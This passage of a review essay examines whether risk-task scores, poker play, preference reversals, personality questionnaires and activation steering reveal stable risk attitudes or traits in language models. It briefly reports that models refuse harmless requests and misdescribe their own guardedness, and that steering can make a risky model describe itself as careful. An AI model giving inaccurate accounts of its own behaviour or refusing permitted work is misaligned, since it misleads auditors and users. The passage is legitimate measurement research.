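A habit of using one end of the rating scale could also produce this regularity, because all three scores depend on the model's own danger ratings. Suppose two models assign the same urgency to every patient, but one always rates the danger 20 points higher. The patients it rates 60 are those the other model rates 40, so it assigns less urgency at a rating of 60 than the other model does. The same happens at other ratings, which makes it seem bolder. If it rates danger high in all three tasks, it will rank as bolder in all three, even though both models make identical decisions. Comparing the models' decisions in identical situations, as well as at equal ratings, would test this explanation, and the trial data are public.

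The drone score has further problems. The model rates the danger after the flight, when it can see a list of its own moves and collisions, so reckless flying could itself raise the rating. The score also counts up-and-down moves as corrections for the wind, but the wind only pushes the drone sideways along the grid, so those moves may mostly be detours around walls. If the drone task is a poor measure, dropping the task makes more sense than dropping the model. The triage and investment tasks rank all six models identically (p = 0.003).

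The investment task also fails to isolate risk attitude. The simulation lists the same expected return for all three assets, so the volatile asset adds risk with almost no extra average gain. A model's choice to buy it may reflect an expectation that volatile assets pay more, rather than an attitude to risk.

The paper uses a hundred people who took the same tasks mainly to show that human risk attitudes vary more widely than those of the six models, which cluster near the human average. Correlating the task results across these people would also show whether the tasks measure anything in common, with far more precision than six models allow.

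### Six models at a poker table

Poker is a different kind of risk task because some of the uncertainty comes from other players. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas hold'em and recorded how often each model voluntarily put chips into a hand and how often it raised before the shared cards appeared. Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself, and another 30 against the five other models.

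The models differed more from one another than from session to session. When playing against copies of themselves, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4-Pro entered roughly 18 to 23 percent of hands, while GPT-5.4 entered about 45 percent. Four models played much the same way against mixed opponents, but GPT-5.4, already the boldest, entered and raised more often, and Gemini, the most cautious, did both less often.

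These results show that a model's style of play repeats and stays mostly the same when its opponents change. They don't show agreement between tasks, because both measures come from the same game and every such raise also counts as entering the hand. A poker style also reflects how well a model judges its cards and what it expects from its opponents, so even a player with no aversion to risk would fold most weak hands.

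Five of the developers also appear in the drone, triage and investment study, although with earlier models. OpenAI's model is the boldest of the five in both studies, while Anthropic's moves from most cautious to second boldest. The rank correlation between the studies is 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the order of DeepSeek and Qwen, which are close together in the poker results. Five pairs of models, with different versions in each pair, are very weak evidence, but they don't support the idea that each developer's models have a characteristic risk attitude that shows in every task.

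### Fifty models on standard economic tasks

A much larger panel gives a less favourable answer. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested 50 models with five methods and ran each method 100 times per model. Their main interest was whether training a model to be ethical makes it more cautious. They also conclude that each model has a stable "risk persona" that shows across tasks and stakes. Two of their methods ask the model to describe itself, by choosing between "risk-loving", "risk-neutral" and "risk-averse" or by rating its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In the other three, it makes a financial choice:

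- In the Gneezy–Potters task, the model has 10 dollars and decides how much to bet. It loses the bet with a probability of 67 percent and wins two and a half times the bet with a probability of 33 percent.
- In the Eckel–Grossman task, it picks one of six options, each with two equally likely payoffs. They range from a sure 28 (option A) to a gamble between 2 and 70 (option F).
- In the investment scenario, it uses a scale from 0 to 10 to divide 100 dollars between a stock index fund and a treasury bond, given the average return and standard deviation of each.

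The models ranked similarly on risk when the stakes changed. When the researchers multiplied the amounts by 10 or 100, the models' ranks in the investment scenario correlated with the original ranks at 0.85 and 0.97. For the other two tasks, the correlations were between 0.67 and 0.80. But changing the sums doesn't change the task, so this is closer to parallel-forms reliability than to convergent validity.

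Ouyang and colleagues test agreement across tasks with regressions that predict the other four results from a model's description of itself as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. The significant coefficients all have the expected sign. In each of the three financial tasks, however, only one of the risk-loving and risk-averse descriptions differs significantly from the risk-neutral one. The regressions also do not compare the financial tasks with one another.

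The paper's published averages make that comparison possible. Across the 50 models, the correlations are:

| Pair of tasks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gneezy–Potters and Eckel–Grossman | −0.06 |
| Eckel–Grossman and investment | 0.22 |
| Gneezy–Potters and investment | 0.31 |

The correlations between the three tasks average 0.16, the same as in the human experiment. Only the correlation of 0.31 is significant at the 5 percent level, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.54. The rating of willingness to take risks also correlates weakly with the three tasks, at 0.04 to 0.23. The published table lists identical figures for two versions of Llama 3.2 on three of the methods, probably because of a copying error, but one wrong row in fifty could not produce correlations this low.

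Noise between runs does not explain the low correlations between tasks. Each average comes from 100 runs and has a reliability of about 0.99, so correcting for attenuation barely changes the correlations. Wording could still be responsible, because each task had only one basic wording. If every task's parallel-forms reliability were only 0.50, the correction would raise the correlation of 0.31 to 0.62. The correlation of −0.06 between the Gneezy–Potters and Eckel–Grossman tasks would become −0.12, so even a large allowance for wording would not make those two tasks agree.

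Two tasks can give very different results for the same model. RakutenAI-7B-chat bet an average of 1 dollar out of 10 in the Gneezy–Potters task, the fourth-lowest of the 50 models. In the investment scenario, it put 80% of its money into the index fund, the second-highest share.

The tasks agree on the direction of models' risk attitudes, but mostly because of how they are designed. A dollar bet in the Gneezy–Potters task gains 15.5 cents on average, and the index fund has a higher average return than the bond, so a risk-neutral chooser would bet or invest everything. A risk-seeking chooser would do the same, because neither task allows a larger amount. All 50 models averaged below the maximum on both tasks. The tasks can measure different degrees of risk aversion, but they cannot distinguish a risk-neutral model from a risk-seeking one.

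Raw scores from different risk tasks are not comparable, so checking whether they agree in amount requires a common scale. Under constant relative risk aversion, Claude Opus 5's token choices for a person imply an *r* of roughly 0.25. A chooser with *r* = 0.25 would bet about 2.70 dollars in the Gneezy–Potters task, a little over a quarter of the maximum, but would pick option E, the second boldest of six, in the Eckel–Grossman task. The same risk attitude can therefore look cautious on one task and bold on another, and the agreement is visible only after both answers are converted to *r*.

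Some models' answers are inconsistent across tasks even after conversion to *r*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet an average of $9.56 in the Gneezy–Potters task, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.05, or almost no risk aversion. But its average choice in the Eckel–Grossman task was between B and C, which requires an *r* of at least 0.71.

These results are strong evidence against one general risk attitude in these 50 models, but the models are old. The researchers accessed the open-weight models in January 2025, and many are small. They also asked the models to answer without reasoning. Newer models that calculate expected values could give much more consistent results across the three tasks.

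### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

Two measures can disagree even when they concern the same gambles. For example, an 80 percent chance of 10 dollars and a 20 percent chance of 40 dollars both have an expected value of 8 dollars. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose the safer gamble in such a pair but name a higher selling price for the riskier one. The same people therefore seem risk-averse when choosing and risk-seeking when pricing.

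A preregistered experiment of 25,920 calls looked for this preference reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles, and separate runs asked for a choice, a price for the safer gamble and a price for the riskier one. Let *c* be the share of runs in which a model chooses the safer gamble, and *v* the share of price comparisons in which it prices the safer gamble higher, with ties split evenly. The rate of disagreement is

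c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

With *c* = 0.80 and *v* = 0.35, for example, the rate is 0.59. Some disagreement can arise from pairing noisy answers alone, because the choices and prices come from separate runs. But the rate cannot fall below the difference between *c* and *v*, here 0.45, no matter how the answers are paired. The table gives averages for the four models in the main prompt format, at the lowest and highest reasoning settings.

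| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and prices disagree | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chooses the safer gamble, prices the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chooses the riskier gamble, prices the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Smallest possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

More reasoning reduced the disagreement in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5. The models rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was better in every respect, so a general inability to compare gambles does not explain the result. Most of the reversals went in the direction that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people.

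Even so, a model can have a stable preference and still show a high rate of disagreement, as O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. Suppose a model always slightly prefers the safer gamble, but the prices it states are much noisier than its choices. It might choose the safer gamble in 95 percent of runs and price it higher in only 55 percent of comparisons. The disagreement rate would then be about 46 percent, and the smallest rate those two figures allow is 40 percent. Nearly all of the disagreement would be in the classic direction, with the model choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher.

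Under the most basic assumptions about noise, a stable preference requires only that both shares fall on the same side of 50 percent. The shares of 95 and 55 percent pass this test, and the earlier example of 80 and 35 percent fails it. O'Donoghue and colleagues applied tests of this kind to 323 earlier experiments on people and could reject stable preferences in only about 20 percent, even under their strictest assumptions. In richer data that link each person's choices and valuations, they rejected stability in about 80 percent of groupings, but choices were more risk-averse than valuations only about half the time.

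The human experiments usually pool many people, which weakens the test because a mixture of stable people can produce almost any combination of shares. A language model can answer the same question hundreds of times, so a researcher can estimate both shares for a single respondent and check whether they fall on opposite sides of one half. The averages in the table do not show how often that happened. Ten runs per question are also rather few. If both true shares were one half, ten runs would still produce an average gap of roughly 0.15, so part of the 27.1 percent is sampling error. With more runs, the percentage of pairs that fail the test would measure inconsistency better than the disagreement rate does.

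A model that recommends the safer of two projects in one part of a software product may put a higher price on the riskier one in another part. A risk score based only on the model's choices does not predict those prices.

### Stated odds and past outcomes

Most laboratory gambles state the odds, but people outside the laboratory often have only a record of past results. Ge and colleagues compared the two formats. One stated each option's payoffs and probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance of 100 dollars. The other listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The models only read these records, whereas people in psychologists' studies of decisions from experience sample the options themselves.

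The frontier reasoning models chose much like an expected-value maximiser whether they saw stated odds or a record. The frontier conversational models moved a long way from that benchmark when they saw a record. A fitted risk-preference parameter, where 1 is risk-neutral and higher values mean more risk seeking, shows the contrast. GPT-5.1's value rose from 0.87 with stated odds to 1.01 with records, while GPT-4.1's rose from 0.79 to 1.53, changing its label from risk-averse to risk-seeking. Across the seven frontier models, the rank correlation between the two formats was about 0.4.

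The exact values are not very reliable because they depend on which version of a four-parameter model the researchers fitted. For the human participants, one version gave a risk parameter of 0.87 and another gave 0.04, although both fitted about equally well. The change in the conversational models' choices is more reliable because it appears without any fitting.

Changing the format of a task can also change a model's beliefs about the odds. If an option with a 70 percent chance of winning pays out in 15 of 20 past trials, a model that reads the record literally will estimate a 75 percent chance and have good reason to favor the option more. To attribute a difference in choices between formats to risk attitude, a researcher would have to ask for the model's estimate of the odds or use records whose frequencies exactly match the stated probabilities.

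### Textbook tasks and new ones

Agreement between tasks could also come from memorised human results. The Eckel–Grossman options in Ouyang and colleagues' prompt are a standard set, and published papers describe how people usually respond to them. A model that recognises the task may reproduce the typical human answer. If it does so on several tasks, it will look moderately risk-averse on all of them and seem to have a coherent attitude. Preference reversals are also well known, so the four models in the pricing experiment may have learned the pattern from descriptions of it.

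Recognising the tasks can also reduce agreement between them. Typical human behaviour differs from task to task, as the balloon and card results show, and a model that imitates it will be inconsistent in the same way. Models that all recall the same answer will differ less from one another, which lowers the correlations. Memory may therefore have played a part even though the correlations among the 50 models are low.

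Changing the numbers only partly addresses memorisation. Ge and colleagues used gambles similar to the classic ones but not copied from them, so a model can't recall an exact answer, though it may still recognise the type of problem. The drone, triage and investment tasks have new stories and scoring, so memory is unlikely to explain their agreement. Their weakness is that all three use the same danger rating.

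A stronger test would use new tasks with as little in common as possible. Models might answer one with a letter, another with a quantity and a third with a sequence of actions, and none would use danger ratings. Each task would state its odds, so that differences in beliefs could not affect the scores, and would come in a recognisable version and a disguised one with the same payoffs. If the models kept the same ranks across the disguised versions of the tasks, memory of the literature would be a poor explanation for the agreement. Memory would be the likely explanation if the ranks agreed only across the recognisable versions.

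The researcher could also write down predictions before running the new tasks. A model whose token choices imply an *r* of 0.25 should bet about 2.70 dollars in a disguised Gneezy–Potters task. If it bet 9 dollars instead, the two tasks would imply different levels of risk aversion, even if both ranked the models in the same order.

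## Whether questionnaires say anything about what a model does

A questionnaire takes much less work to run than a set of new tasks. If a model's answers to questions about risk predicted its choices, a company could ask a few dozen questions instead of running gambles and simulated portfolios. Much of the evidence on whether such answers predict what a model does comes from personality tests, especially those for the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

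As Lin explains, validity is a property of a particular interpretation of a score, not of the questionnaire. A high extraversion score might mean that a model answers questionnaires in a certain way, that it can portray an extravert, or that it is outgoing with users. Evidence that strongly supports one of these interpretations can give almost no support to another.

### The case for questionnaires

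The most detailed defence comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. Their argument has four premises:

1. The answers are reliable. Items about the same trait agree with each other.
2. The scores converge. Two questionnaires agree more closely about the same trait than about different traits.
3. The scores relate to other properties as they do in people. For example, high agreeableness goes with low aggression.
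4. The scores match behaviour. A model that scores high on a trait also shows that trait in the text it writes.

In one study, researchers gave 18 models a 300-item personality inventory, a 44-item inventory and 11 tests of related properties. Larger models trained to follow instructions did well by the standards of human tests. In Google's Flan-PaLM 540B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two inventories had an average correlation of 0.90, about 0.5 higher than for different traits. Flan-PaLM's conscientiousness scores also had a correlation of 0.74 with its scores for valuing achievement on another questionnaire. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, did badly. In the three base versions of Llama 2, scores on the two inventories were practically unrelated.

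To test whether questionnaire scores are linked to behaviour, the researchers had four models write social media posts and used a text-analysis program to rate the personality in the posts. These ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. A peer-reviewed version of the work appeared in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, an article from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García says that the method can test how well an evaluation predicts real-world behaviour.

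### Fifty biographies and one model

A correlation requires respondents who differ, and since each of these correlations comes from a single model, the differences had to come from the prompts. The researchers combined 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the rating scale, which gave 1,250 artificial respondents per model. The biographies include remarks such as "I like to remodel homes", and each prompt tells the model to give answers that match the biography.

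Suppose an actor fills in two personality tests as each of 50 characters. If the actor is good, the two tests will agree closely about which characters are outgoing and which are anxious. This agreement shows that the actor understands the questions and can keep a character consistent, but not whether the actor is outgoing.

The results for language models are good evidence that a large instruction-trained model takes the content of an item into account, since the base models' answers fail the same checks. They also matter to a company that deploys a model with a character description in its system prompt, because the respondent is then the model and the prompt together. But they do not show that the model has a personality of its own when it is not given a character, or that a questionnaire can rank different models. Serapio-García and colleagues mostly avoid claiming this. They call the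 personality "synthetic" and suggest that the abilities behind instruction-following and language comprehension also help a model to emulate traits.

The posts have the same limitation. The researchers varied the personality of the posts by describing a character with adjectives such as "talkative" or "anxious" at nine levels of intensity, and they used the same 2,250 character prompts for the questionnaire. The level in the prompt had an average correlation of about 0.77 with the personality in the posts. Its average correlation with the questionnaire scores was at least 0.80 for nearly all the models in the shaping experiment. If that second correlation were 0.85, and the questionnaire and posts shared only the prompt, they would still correlate at 0.77 × 0.85, or about 0.65. This calculation is rough because the published correlations are of different types, but the result is close to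 the reported correlation of 0.67.

The prompt might produce this correlation by putting the model into one internal state that shapes both its answers and its posts, or by separately cueing the answers an anxious person would give and the posts they would write. Only the shared state would be a disposition in the usual sense, and correlations between outputs can't distinguish the two cases.

The comparison with people is also less favourable than it looks. The prompts assigned levels of each trait from "extremely" low to "extremely" high, and such a wide range raises a correlation. Ordinary people differ less than that, and they write their posts without being assigned a personality.

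### Agreeing with opposite statements

Without a character prompt, models show some odd response patterns. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave three models a 50-item questionnaire and compared them with about a million people. The models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. (The same four researchers presented related work in 2023 with Florian Dorner as first author, so other papers often cite it as Dorner et al.)

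One measure of "agree bias" is the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average score on reverse-keyed items after flipping. On a five-point scale, people average about zero, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. GPT-4 had a larger bias than 89 percent of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. The measure is twice the response bias in the measurement model of Meyer and colleagues, who found the same kind of bias in newer language models.

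The criticism that models tend to agree with items regardless of content is serious for tests with few reverse-keyed items, but much weaker for a balanced test such as the 300-item inventory. A habit of agreeing therefore cannot by itself explain why persona-prompted scores on that inventory converge with scores on another test, though it can explain why an unprompted model's raw answers look like a personality.

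### When the items do not form the expected traits

Test designers add up the answers to items about parties, conversation and assertiveness because, in people, those answers rise and fall together. Sühr and colleagues checked for this pattern by giving three models 100 character descriptions and a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. They used factor analysis to look for a few unobserved variables that could explain the correlations between items. In people, the items form five fairly clean groups, but none of the models produced those groups.

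GPT-4's average alpha was at least 0.90, against 0.87 for people, even though a model with one factor per trait fitted its answers badly. The fit was at best 0.78 on an index where 0.95 counts as acceptable. The human answers scored only 0.79 on the same index, so this comparison alone is only weak evidence against GPT-4's answers. When the researchers divided each trait into three narrower parts, as the questionnaire's designers do, the fit rose to 0.90 for people but fell to 0.55 or lower for GPT-4.

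Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, reached an even more negative conclusion without using characters. They gave a personality questionnaire and a test of "dark" traits to 365 people and collected about 400 completed sets from each of three GPT models. The personality items grouped roughly as expected in the people's answers, but mostly arbitrarily in those from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, where the first group consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made the analysis impossible for that model.

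The study shows how average scores can mislead. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty and on rage at not getting its way, which could easily have led someone to warn that the model was dangerous. But in its answers, all the dark traits correlated positively with honesty and humility, at about 0.4, whereas in people these correlations were between −0.33 and −0.57. GPT-4's correlations were negative, as theory predicts, so a researcher who looked only at total scores might have declared the test valid for GPT-4 even though the test's items did not form sensible groups.

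The lack of structure does not prove that the models have no dispositions. The 400 sets from one model differ only through sampling and the temperature setting, so there is little reason to expect personality factors in them. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis requires treating a model as a population rather than an individual. To compare model versions, a researcher would need one averaged profile from each of many models.

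Having the model portray characters does not solve this problem, because the structure then depends on which characters the researcher chooses. Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, had GPT-4 portray 310 people with varied occupations and rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives. The ratings had a partly human-like structure. In the six-factor solution, three factors had alphas above 0.9 and three had negative alphas. The paper also cites a study in which a different set of characters changed the correlations between traits. The structure found across characters, whether sensible or poor, is therefore weak evidence about whether the underlying model has traits.

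### Comparing answers with behaviour

The dispute about factors matters less if the scores predict what a model does. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *The Personality Illusion*, using 12 instruction-trained models. The models completed questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation, which covers self-control and pursuing goals. They also did tasks that measured risk-taking (using a version of the Columbia Card Task), social stereotyping, honesty about their own confidence, and sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion.

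For most pairs of trait and task, earlier research on people gave an expected direction for the association. For example, people with more self-regulation tend to take fewer risks. Only about 24 percent of the associations in the models were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those had the expected direction, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Larger models did somewhat better. The match was 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance.

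The figures for individual models are weaker evidence than they seem. Each compares changes in one model's self-report with changes in its behaviour across three system prompts, three temperatures and three repeats. A model with a perfectly stable personality would show no changes to compare, so a result near 50 percent could come from a very consistent model or a very inconsistent one. Someone choosing between models needs to know whether those that report more self-control also take fewer risks, and a sample of 12 models allows only a rough estimate of that.

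Han and colleagues also told the models to portray someone with high self-regulation. Self-reported self-regulation rose under all three versions of the prompt, and conscientiousness rose even more. But the number of cards the models chose did not reliably indicate whether they had received the instruction. This is a more direct problem for the argument from social media posts, because it shows that a character prompt can change a questionnaire score without changing a risky choice.

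Other studies have found that characters do affect risk-taking. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) asked GPT-4o what sure amount it considered equal in value to each of a series of gambles. Without a character, the model was risk-neutral. Personality prompts made it risk-averse or risk-seeking, and openness had the largest effect, as it does in some research on people. The older GPT-4 Turbo was less consistent. Its valuations changed steadily when the prompt made one adjective more extreme, but not when the prompt switched to the opposite adjective. Mercer and colleagues also describe a study in which characters' risk-taking followed human patterns but their ethical decisions did not.

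Several differences could explain the conflict. Openness and self-regulation are different traits, and stating a value for a gamble is a different task from choosing a number of cards. Han and colleagues also pooled results from small and large models, while the positive result comes from GPT-4o. In any case, a shift under a personality prompt shows only that the model can apply a description to a gamble.

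### Better questions for a language model

Defenders of questionnaires can reply that the problem lies in items written for humans. A language model does not go to parties, but it may consistently tend to refuse requests or write long answers. The critics partly agree. Sühr and colleagues suggest using their methods to define new personality constructs for language models.

Researchers can also describe a situation and ask what the model would do. Contreras discusses TRAIT, a test that adds short scenarios to the usual rating items and reportedly gives more reliable results. In another study Contreras cites, Mixtral 8x7B scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on an ordinary questionnaire and 5 out of 5 in a scenario. Scenarios are closer to real use, which is a possible reason to trust the second score more. They have narrowed the gap between models' answers and their behaviour but have not closed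 it.

Researchers can also ask narrower questions, such as how many cards a model would turn over in a game. The answer should predict the model's play better than its rating of how talkative it is. Earlier work summarised by Kocielnik and colleagues found that such stated intentions match behaviour, but only within one session and only for behaviour the model can deliberately control. The match may simply reflect the model staying consistent with its own earlier text.

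Contreras tried a third approach and wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers without being asked, refusing harmless requests and agreeing too readily with users. Of these, 240 asked directly about a tendency and 60 described scenarios. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times at a temperature of 1. Contreras then used the answers to the direct items to find five groups of related items, so the traits came from the models' data and not from human psychology. The final questionnaire has 100 items, and the alphas of its five scales range from 0.930 to 0.974. The groups also reappeared when Contreras split the data in half.

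To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each model 20 everyday requests, five times each. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of the replies, and three language models rated all of them. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Alpha | Self-report and human ratings | Human and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user and engages) | 0.972 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
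| Deference (stays within the request, withholds judgement) | 0.974 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | 0.936 | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, confident, opinionated) | 0.930 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers, introductions and offers) | 0.940 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The models' self-reports correlated at only 0.09 on average with human ratings, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The result for guardedness is the most telling because people rated that trait most reliably, yet the self-reports did not show which models were more guarded. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick also described itself as less guarded than average, and people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded.

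Noise in the ratings does not account for these results. With the reliabilities Contreras reports, perfect self-knowledge would have produced an observed correlation of about 0.76 for guardedness. Correcting the observed correlation for attenuation makes it slightly more negative, at −0.18. Verbosity is a partial exception, with a corrected correlation of 0.71, but the interval for the raw correlation includes zero, and self-reported verbosity had almost no relation to the number of words a model wrote.

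Validating the questionnaire against AI judges alone might have led to a more favourable conclusion. For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings of the same behaviour. The difference is just significant (p = 0.04) before any correction for testing several traits. It may arise because the AI ratings and the models' self-reports both reflect an idea of a good assistant that people do not share.

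These results cannot be explained by the questions being about human life, but they do not show that every possible self-report is useless. Only four of the 20 requests targeted each trait, so the behavioural sample is narrow. The intervals for individual traits are also wide enough to include moderate correlations. However, when Contreras compared direct questions and scenarios about the same tendency, the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.067. At least one format must be a poor measure of the tendency, but the results do not show which.

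### Changing the model from the inside

Correlations can't show whether a questionnaire and a risk task draw on the same thing inside a model. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this more directly with activation steering, a technique that changes a model's internal calculations while it answers. As a model reads a prompt, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A researcher records them for two contrasting sets of prompts, for example descriptions of adventurous people and descriptions of careful people, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction, *v*. The researcher then adds or subtracts some of it while the model does something else:

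new activations = old activations ± α × σ × v

Here *v* has length one, σ is how much the activations normally vary along that direction, and α sets how much of the direction is added or subtracted. The effect on an answer is the difference between the answer when the direction is added and the answer when it is subtracted. If one internal disposition controls both what a model reports and what it does, a direction that changes the disposition should change both.

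The researchers built directions in nine ways and tested them in four open-weight models, using the card and balloon tasks and two questionnaires. The questionnaires were the risk scale DOSPERT and a Big Five inventory scored for the personality profile that goes with risk-taking in people. The researchers counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions. The table gives the median effects in those units.

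| Source of the direction | Effect on risk tasks | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five descriptions | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices in a task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take risks in a task | 6.2 | 33.4 on DOSPERT, 6.9 on the Big Five |

Directions derived from the two kinds of personality description passed the threshold in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests and in none of 40 behavioural tests. Applying them more strongly did not help. Directions derived from the models' own choices passed in all 16 behavioural tests but had weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires.

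The direction derived from task instructions seemed to affect both questionnaire answers and behaviour, as a general disposition would. But the instructions included phrases such as "Flip as many cards as possible", so the direction might have represented large numbers as well as risk. When the researchers removed the parts that reflected such cues, only 32 percent of the effect on behaviour remained, and it no longer passed the threshold. Directions derived from the models' own choices kept 74 percent of their effect after the same treatment.

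The directions that changed behaviour were also nearly at right angles to those that changed questionnaire answers, and removing any overlap barely weakened either group. By combining one direction of each kind, the researchers could make a model's questionnaire answers more cautious while making its behaviour riskier, or the reverse. This worked in 69 to 89 percent of attempts, depending on the model. The result is expected when two independent effects are added, so it provides little further evidence about the model's structure. It matters for auditing, though, because someone with access to the activations could make a risky model describe itself as careful.

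### What the steering results imply for a single disposition

The results are strong evidence against these four models having a single internal setting for risk that both responds to personality descriptions and governs choices. They also help clarify the ambiguity in the study of social media posts. Giving a model a description of a risk-taker can evidently change its self-description without changing its choices, so agreement between two kinds of text may not extend to decisions.

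A direction built from the model's choices in one task had only 7 percent of its effect in the other. This could mean that the model has no general risk attitude in its choices either, but the poor transfer could also come from how the researchers built the directions. They compared card boards on which the model chose to turn over many cards with boards on which it chose to turn over few. A model turns over more cards when the odds are good, so the direction may partly represent how favourable a board looks. That is a belief about the game rather than an attitude to risk, and there is no reason for it to carry over to the balloon task. Comparing different choices on the same board, or on boards with equal odds, would better isolate the attitude.

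Failing to find a shared direction also does not prove that none exists. The method assumes that a disposition corresponds to a straight line in the model's activations, so it could miss a more complicated representation. Removing directions from the activations while the model was answering caused much larger losses than editing only the steering direction. The two kinds of output may therefore share some later processing, although part of that loss probably came from disrupting the model's ability to answer at all.

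The four models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, because steering requires access to activations that the companies behind frontier models do not provide. Size could matter. In the study by Han and colleagues, the larger models showed somewhat more human-like links between self-report and behaviour, and personality prompts did change GPT-4o's valuations of gambles. Kocielnik and colleagues also cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on risky choices led models to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Training can apparently link behaviour to self-description even if short descriptions of a person do not. Kocielnik and colleagues tested single decisions, so their results do not show what happens when a model works on a long task.

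### Which criticisms apply to risk questionnaires

Response bias affects risk questionnaires just as much as personality tests, since Meyer and colleagues found more of it in risk instruments. The problem with characters also applies, because their scores on a risk questionnaire cannot show that one model version is more cautious than another.

Models' answers about risk also match their behaviour poorly. Across the 50 models that Ouyang and colleagues studied, self-rated willingness to take risks was only weakly related to financial choices. The steering experiment suggests a similar gap even for DOSPERT, which asks about risky acts directly. People's self-reports also agree poorly with their choices in risk tasks, so a low correlation is not peculiar to language models. It is still a good reason not to use a questionnaire in place of the choices that matter.

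The failure to reproduce five personality factors does not show that risk questionnaires would fail too. A risk questionnaire does not depend on the five-factor structure, and its items could form a sensible scale in a model even if the extraversion items do not. Researchers therefore have to test the structure of each risk questionnaire separately.

Social desirability bias probably affects answers to some risk questions and not others. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found that this bias shifted GPT-4's Big Five scores by an average of 0.81 points on the standard version and 0.38 points when all the items were reverse-coded. Paraphrasing the questions did not remove it. The researchers suspect that the bias is weaker for properties that carry less social judgement. DOSPERT's questions about unethical or unhealthy acts carry more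 social judgement than a question about investing part of one's income. A model could therefore get a low total score because it gives socially desirable answers about cheating and smoking, and still take large financial risks.

Risk questionnaires are easier to check against behavior than personality tests. Checking a model's agreeableness requires people to judge its conversations, but a gamble has known odds and payoffs, so a researcher can compare the model's answers with its choices without raters. Because risk tasks often give conflicting results, the researcher should say in advance which choices the questionnaire is supposed to predict. A useful test would give many models without assigned characters a balanced set of financial questions and a set of unfamiliar investment choices. Contreras estimates that this test would need about 50 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting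 a true correlation of 0.40, and more if many of the models were related.

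## Telling a risk attitude from arithmetic, caution and refusal

A gamble with known odds and payoffs avoids many of the problems of a questionnaire, but a model can still turn it down for reasons other than a dislike of risk. Discriminant validity is the evidence that a test does not simply measure some other property. The usual check is to measure the other property separately and correlate it with the risk score. That correlation should be low, and clearly lower than the correlation between two risk tests. If a risk score correlates at 0.3 with a second risk task and at 0.7 with an arithmetic test, it probably measures arithmetic ability rather than risk attitude.

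For language models, at least five other properties can produce what looks like a risk attitude.

| Rival explanation | How it imitates a risk attitude |
|---|---|
| Skill at calculating expected value | The model looks bold when gambles pay more on average and cautious when sure amounts do |
| General caution from safety training | The model avoids anything that resembles gambling or harm, whatever the odds |
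| Refusal | The answers that remain are an unrepresentative selection |
| Guesses about what the user wants | The model chooses as it thinks a cautious person would |
| Diminishing value of the good | Later units matter less than earlier ones, so a sure amount wins without any dislike of uncertainty |

Correlations don't help if all the models in a panel are equally good at arithmetic or equally cautious. A researcher then has to change one feature of the choice, such as who receives the payoff, and see whether the answers change.

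### A model that always picks the higher average

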